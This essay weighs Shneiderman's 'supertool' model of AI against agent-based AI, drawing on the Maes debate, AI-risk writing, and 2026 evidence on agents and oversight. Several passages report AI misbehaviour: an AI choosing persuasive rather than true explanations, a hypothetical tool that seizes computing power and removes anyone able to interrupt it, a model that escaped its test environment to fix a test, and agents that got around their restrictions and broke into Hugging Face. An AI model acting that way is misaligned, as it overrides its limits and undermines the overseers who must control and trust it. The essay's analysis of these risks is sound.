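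*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) looked at that question in four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors there used the AI for some colonoscopies but not others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the clinics introduced it with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier patients and 22.4% of the later ones.

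A drop of six percentage points in a few months is worrying, especially since these were experienced doctors. But the researchers did not assign patients at random to the earlier or later period, so differences between the patients or changes at the clinics could explain some of it. The study also can't show whether the doctors would recover with practice. Still, this is the harm that Andrada warned about, and it appeared in a setting that meets most of Shneiderman's requirements. The AI only highlighted possible growths on a screen, and the doctor stayed in charge. Human control may therefore not be enough to protect a skill. Doctors might also need regular practice without the AI, which depends more on how clinics organize their work than on how designers build the interface.

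### Shah's hammer

An instrument can also affect how people judge their own knowledge. Chirag Shah argued that AI systems do this and a hammer does not, a comparison Shneiderman reported in his March 2026 newsletter. Shah added that AI systems, again unlike a hammer, blur who deserves credit for knowing something and who is accountable for it.

Shah then conceded that "supertool" captures his point well and said he wished he had used the word. This seems too generous, because "super" conveys that a tool is powerful, while Shah was describing a tool that changes its user. Telescopes and bulldozers are also supertools, but a bulldozer doesn't give its driver a false idea of how much he knows. *AI as an Epistemic Technology* comes closer to Shah's point when it distinguishes AI from other technologies as one designed primarily for work with knowledge.

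Shneiderman and Shah agree on more than their exchange suggests. In a December 2025 article, Shah and Lynda Tamine argued that the phrase "human-AI collaboration" misrepresents what happens when people look for information with AI. Shah wants AI systems to act as scaffolds that support learning instead of bypassing it. A scaffold is a useful contrast to Shneiderman's telescope because builders take it down once the building can stand without it, while astronomers continue to need telescopes.

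In the same newsletter, Shneiderman pointed to a March 2026 study in *Science* by Myra Cheng and colleagues on sycophantic chatbots, which tell users what they want to hear. People who received sycophantic responses became more convinced that they were "in the right" and less willing to apologize or repair a relationship. They also rated these responses as higher in quality. Shneiderman was particularly interested in the finding that people became less willing to take responsibility for their actions, since he wants tools to make responsibility clearer.

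A telescope with a flawed lens can mislead people too, but the flaw doesn't depend on what the astronomer hopes to see, and another astronomer can discover it with a different telescope. Someone who has just received a flattering answer from an AI has little reason to seek a second opinion.

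## Why do others expect AI agents to displace supertools?

Some people expect agents to displace supertools because users have too little time and training to direct every step of their software's work. Others, mostly writers on AI risk, think that systems that act on their own will outperform systems that wait for a person. Both groups challenge Shneiderman's forecast about which products will succeed. The writers on AI risk also doubt that a very capable system can be just a tool.

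### The 1997 debate

Pattie Maes, who founded the Software Agents Group at the MIT Media Lab, debated Shneiderman at two conferences in 1997. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts. Maes argued that the style of interface Shneiderman favored no longer suited the way people used computers. In the 1970s a computer held a limited number of files, and its user had put each one there. By 1997 people were using the web, which changed constantly and which nobody had organized. Many of the new users had no training, and they had more and more to keep track of. Maes thought that overloaded people would have to delegate to software, as professors delegate to students.

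One of her group's agents, Kasbah, sold secondhand goods. The owner of a CD could tell it to ask for $12, accept no less than $9 and finish within two months. The agent would then haggle with other people's agents.

Shneiderman answered that users need to be able to predict what a system will do, because otherwise they can't control it or take responsibility for the results. In cockpits and nuclear control rooms, he said, operators who are unsure what an automatic system will do tend to switch it off in an emergency, even when it could have helped. He also showed a chart of 4,700 young offenders' cases in which some odd lines turned out to be drug arrests from a single day in one county. He doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate everything a person might notice in such a chart. A CHI 97 press release for one of the debates (1997) added that most people want "control and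 a sense of accomplishment".

Maes didn't think this was true of every task. She said she wouldn't fix her car's engine even if the car had a perfect interface for it. But she agreed that users must be able to understand an agent and bypass it, and she limited her own work to tasks where mistakes do little harm, such as suggesting a web page. Shneiderman conceded "half a point". He accepted software that adapts to its user "below the table", the way a car engine adjusts its fuel mixture, as long as what the user sees stays predictable.

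Maes also suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a sort of agent. A colleague was taking pictures with it during the debate, and most came out blurred because the camera had focused on a poster in the background. Shneiderman took this as a lesson that agents don't always do what people expect. He blamed himself and the photographer, and possibly the manufacturer for failing to provide feedback. Two decades later, he used the phone camera as his model of a supertool. His change of view is reasonable, since phones now let people see and correct the focus, but it suggests that the same automation can count as an agent or a tool depending on its interface.

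For about 25 years, Shneiderman's forecast held up better than Maes's. People found things on the web mainly by typing into search engines and choosing from the results, while software that learned their tastes mostly worked in the background, making recommendations. His doubts about natural language, which he repeated in 1997, have held up less well, as has his prediction in the debate that social interfaces were not the future of computing. Chatbots, which combine natural language with a social interface, are now among the most widely used software in the world.

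Maes has become more critical of how companies build agents. When Rogers interviewed her for WIRED in January 2025 (*AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do?*), he found her as optimistic as ever about personal automation, but she called engineers "extremely naive" about how people interact with computers. She said agents are still easy to trick, users trust them too much, and this recklessness could bring on another "AI winter", a collapse of interest and funding. In MIT Media Lab's *Mr. Maeda's Cozy AI Kitchen*, she says AI research should aim for tools that help people make better decisions, a goal close to Shneiderman's own. They still disagree, mostly about how much people will want to delegate.

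### Can a very capable AI stay a tool?

The debate about AI risk includes an idea similar to the supertool. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) criticized a research group that feared a highly intelligent AI would destroy humanity if its goals were even slightly wrong. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought the group had neglected a safer design, which he called "tool" AI.

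In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would best achieve some aim, given the available data. The tool then shows a person the answer and explains it, while the agent carries out the action. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but leaves the driving to the user. He believed programmers could usually separate the calculation from the action, and he expected advanced AI to work as a tool by default because practically all existing software could work that way.

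Karnofsky's tool AI is narrower than Shneiderman's supertool because it only advises. Shneiderman also accepts tools that act on the world, such as dishwashers and surgical robots, because a person stays in control of them. But both men see tools as the form technology normally takes.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the group that Karnofsky had criticized, disputed this in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He pointed out that most software acts without asking the user for approval. For example, computers reallocate memory automatically, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People overlook this software because they notice only the part they interact with. This is a good objection to Karnofsky, but Shneiderman had already allowed for such automation in 1997 with his example of an engine and its fuel mixture. He objects only when hidden automation makes the result unpredictable.

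Yudkowsky's point about explanations is harder for Shneiderman to answer. If an AI proposes a DNA sequence to produce a cancer-curing protein, people may have no way to work out for themselves whether it is right. They would approve the plan on faith, and their control would be a formality. Asking the AI for convincing explanations could make things worse, because it would then choose its words for their effect on the listener, as flattering chatbots do in a mild way. A laboratory could still test the protein, but some plans are too slow or too dangerous to test.

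In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a tool as "a system not designed to exhibit goal-directed behaviour", according to *Superintelligence 16 Tool AIs*, an online reading group's discussion of the book. He argued that ordinary software could not replace general intelligence, because a modern economy involves too many different tasks, and they keep changing. A tool versatile enough to do them all would need a powerful method of searching for solutions. That search might produce a plan that starts by acquiring more computing power and removing anyone who could interrupt it. Bostrom concluded that a tool could act like an agent without anyone intending it, and that it might be safer to build an agent deliberately, so that its goals are easier to see.

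Events have supported Bostrom on generality. Eric Drexler, an engineer, argued in 2019 that companies would build many specialized AI services instead of general agents. According to a 2019 review on the blog Slate Star Codex, there was no reason for one AI to do the jobs of both Google Translate and AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go. Companies now sell single models that translate, write software and prove theorems.

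Bostrom's argument is weaker when it moves from searching to acting. A program can find a dangerous plan and just display it, and the catastrophe in his example begins only when the software carries out the plan. One member of the reading group argued that a tool is safer because it "defaults to doing nothing". That is an advantage as long as the system can't act during its search, but many current systems run programs and look things up online while working out an answer.

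*Tools want to become agents*, a short forum post, suggests that a tool's own recommendations could also lead people to use it as an agent. When someone asks an AI tool for the best plan, the AI itself is a very useful resource for carrying it out, so the best plan will often be to let it act. The person can refuse, but would be rejecting the plan that the tool ranks highest.

Yudkowsky and Bostrom mainly dispute Shneiderman's claim about what AI is. If they are right, someone can set out to build a tool, sincerely call it one, and still end up with something that behaves like an agent.

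### Speed, competition and learning

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the independent writer Gwern Branwen made the fullest case against the forecast. Branwen argued that agents will beat tools in the market because people are slow, and that agents will also be more intelligent.

The argument about speed uses Amdahl's law. If a person takes up a fraction *h* of a process's total time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*h* times as fast. Suppose an AI works on a task for nine hours and a person spends one hour checking the result. Here *h* is 0.1, so even an infinitely fast AI would make the process only ten times as fast. The checking would then take up all the time, and a company would have a strong reason to drop it.

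The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that someone checks every result before the work continues. A company can instead check a sample, or only the riskiest steps. Shneiderman's control centers work somewhat like this, with a few clinicians watching hundreds of devices. This saves time, but each person sees less of what the machines do.

Checking can also be worth the delay. Branwen mentions Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $400 million in under an hour in 2012 when its software malfunctioned. He thinks no high-speed trading firm could stay profitable with many people in the loop. Shneiderman cites flash crashes as a reason to avoid autonomy. The two positions are compatible, because competition can push firms toward a practice they would be better off without. Branwen's argument is therefore a much stronger objection to Shneiderman's forecast than to his advice, though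 it suggests that advice alone won't be enough.

Branwen's best example of people becoming unnecessary is "advanced chess", where a human and a computer play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, the humans mostly picked from the computer's suggestions. From around 2007, Branwen writes, human errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided the games. But everyone agrees on what counts as winning at chess. When a company designs an app or a patient chooses a treatment, people also have to decide what would count as a good result, and a more capable machine doesn't make that unnecessary.

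Branwen argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools because a system learns better when it can choose its own actions. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself, which let it try positions that never appeared in those games. Branwen adds that an agent can always choose to only answer questions, as a tool does, so with enough experience it should never do worse than a tool.

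This shows that the best systems will probably learn by acting, but that doesn't mean the finished product has to act. A chess program can learn from millions of games against itself and then only suggest moves to a person. Branwen also counts a model's choice of which part of an image to examine as an action, which is very different from sending an email. Shneiderman's combined designs, with AI inside and a tool-like interface outside, could use any of these methods.

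The training may still affect how the product behaves. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on AI risk, argues that AIs become "more driven" as developers train them to be more effective. One of its examples is an OpenAI model that got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. If this tendency is general, an AI with a tool-like interface may still act as an agent.

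### How the forecasts have fared

Shneiderman's forecast that supertools are "more likely" than teammates has no deadline, so nobody can show that it has failed. The evidence through late 2026 is mixed, and much of it comes from AI companies' accounts of their own work.

Anthropic's October 2026 securities filing is striking evidence against Shneiderman's case. Ducellier (2026) reported in *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* that Anthropic's model Claude now writes 90% of the company's code. Engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing it line by line, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026).

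The share of code that a machine writes is a poor measure of its independence. A compiler writes all the processor instructions for a program, translating them from the programmer's text, but is not considered an agent. A more relevant figure from Anthropic is the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". Reuters (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, reported the company's statement that this share is 26%. Anthropic's own September 2026 post on the pace of AI development put it at under 1% in February. Although the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's models and people still supervise the work, a machine that leads a project is doing what Shneiderman reserves for people.

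Google DeepMind's figures fit Shneiderman's case better. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. This looks like the combination of high automation and high human control that he recommends. However, "steer" could mean anything from planning the whole change to correcting it once, so we can tell from the figure that people are involved, but not how much they decide.

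Shneiderman's 2020 remark that people author the scientific papers is no longer always true. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about transformations of infinite-dimensional spaces. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026), on the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

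Astronomers do the thinking when they use Hubble, but in this case the model found the argument and people checked it. That is strong evidence against Shneiderman's view that people are always the creative force in discovery. It doesn't affect his view of accountability, because Anthropic would have had to answer for a mistake.

Evidence from ordinary users supports some of his older complaints. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) asked 31 people to try two commercial agents, Operator and Manus, while thinking aloud. They mostly completed their tasks, which the researchers had designed to be simple, and were generally impressed. But they misjudged what the agents could do and found the agents' messages overwhelming. The agents also relied on users' trust without first showing they were reliable, didn't adapt well to different ways of working, and were bad at recognizing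 their own limits.

More capable models may identify their limits more accurately, but somebody still has to design how an agent reports its progress and lets people intervene. Shneiderman complained in 1997 that agent researchers neglected this design work. The study supports his forecast less strongly, since people who struggle with a product but are still impressed by it may well keep using it.

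### Limiting what agents may do

Even if agents win in the market, people can still argue that companies should restrict them. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Margaret Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Hugging Face describe five levels of autonomy. At the lowest, a program displays a model's output. Further up, the model chooses which functions to run and decides when to continue. At the top, it writes and runs new code beyond any limits developers have set. They argue that the risks grow as people give up control. For example, one mistake can lead to others, and an outsider can hijack an agent to steal confidential information. They recommend systems that keep some human control.

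Shneiderman would welcome the conclusion, although he thinks it is a mistake to put human control and machine autonomy on a single scale, as their levels do. The proposal also depends heavily on the limits placed on agents. Coding agents already write and run their own programs, so they stay below the top level only while the restrictions around them hold.

Restrictions on AI agents don't always hold. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, as the evaluation group METR described in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). This supports Shneiderman's warning about starting from autonomy, because the agents did serious harm that their operators had not asked for. It also makes his claim that any computer is just a tool harder to defend. He can rightly reply that OpenAI is responsible,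 but investigators who want to prevent another break-in have to ask what the agents were pursuing and why they got around their restrictions, which nobody needs to ask about a telescope.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, would build AI that doesn't pursue goals at all. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that builds theories to explain what it observes and answers questions with explicit estimates of uncertainty. It is closer to Karnofsky's tool AI than to a supertool, because its safety is supposed to come from how it works internally rather than from a user's controls. Branwen's objection about competition still applies, because many customers will want AI that does tasks as well as answering questions. Bengio and his colleagues partly allow for this by suggesting that a Scientist AI could also serve as a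 guardrail on agents that other people build.

Microsoft accepts in its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct that models will carry out tasks on their own, but it ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. This applies Shneiderman's advice to agents. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so it is too early to say whether models would follow it, or whether customers would put up with an agent that fails at tasks a competitor's agent completes.
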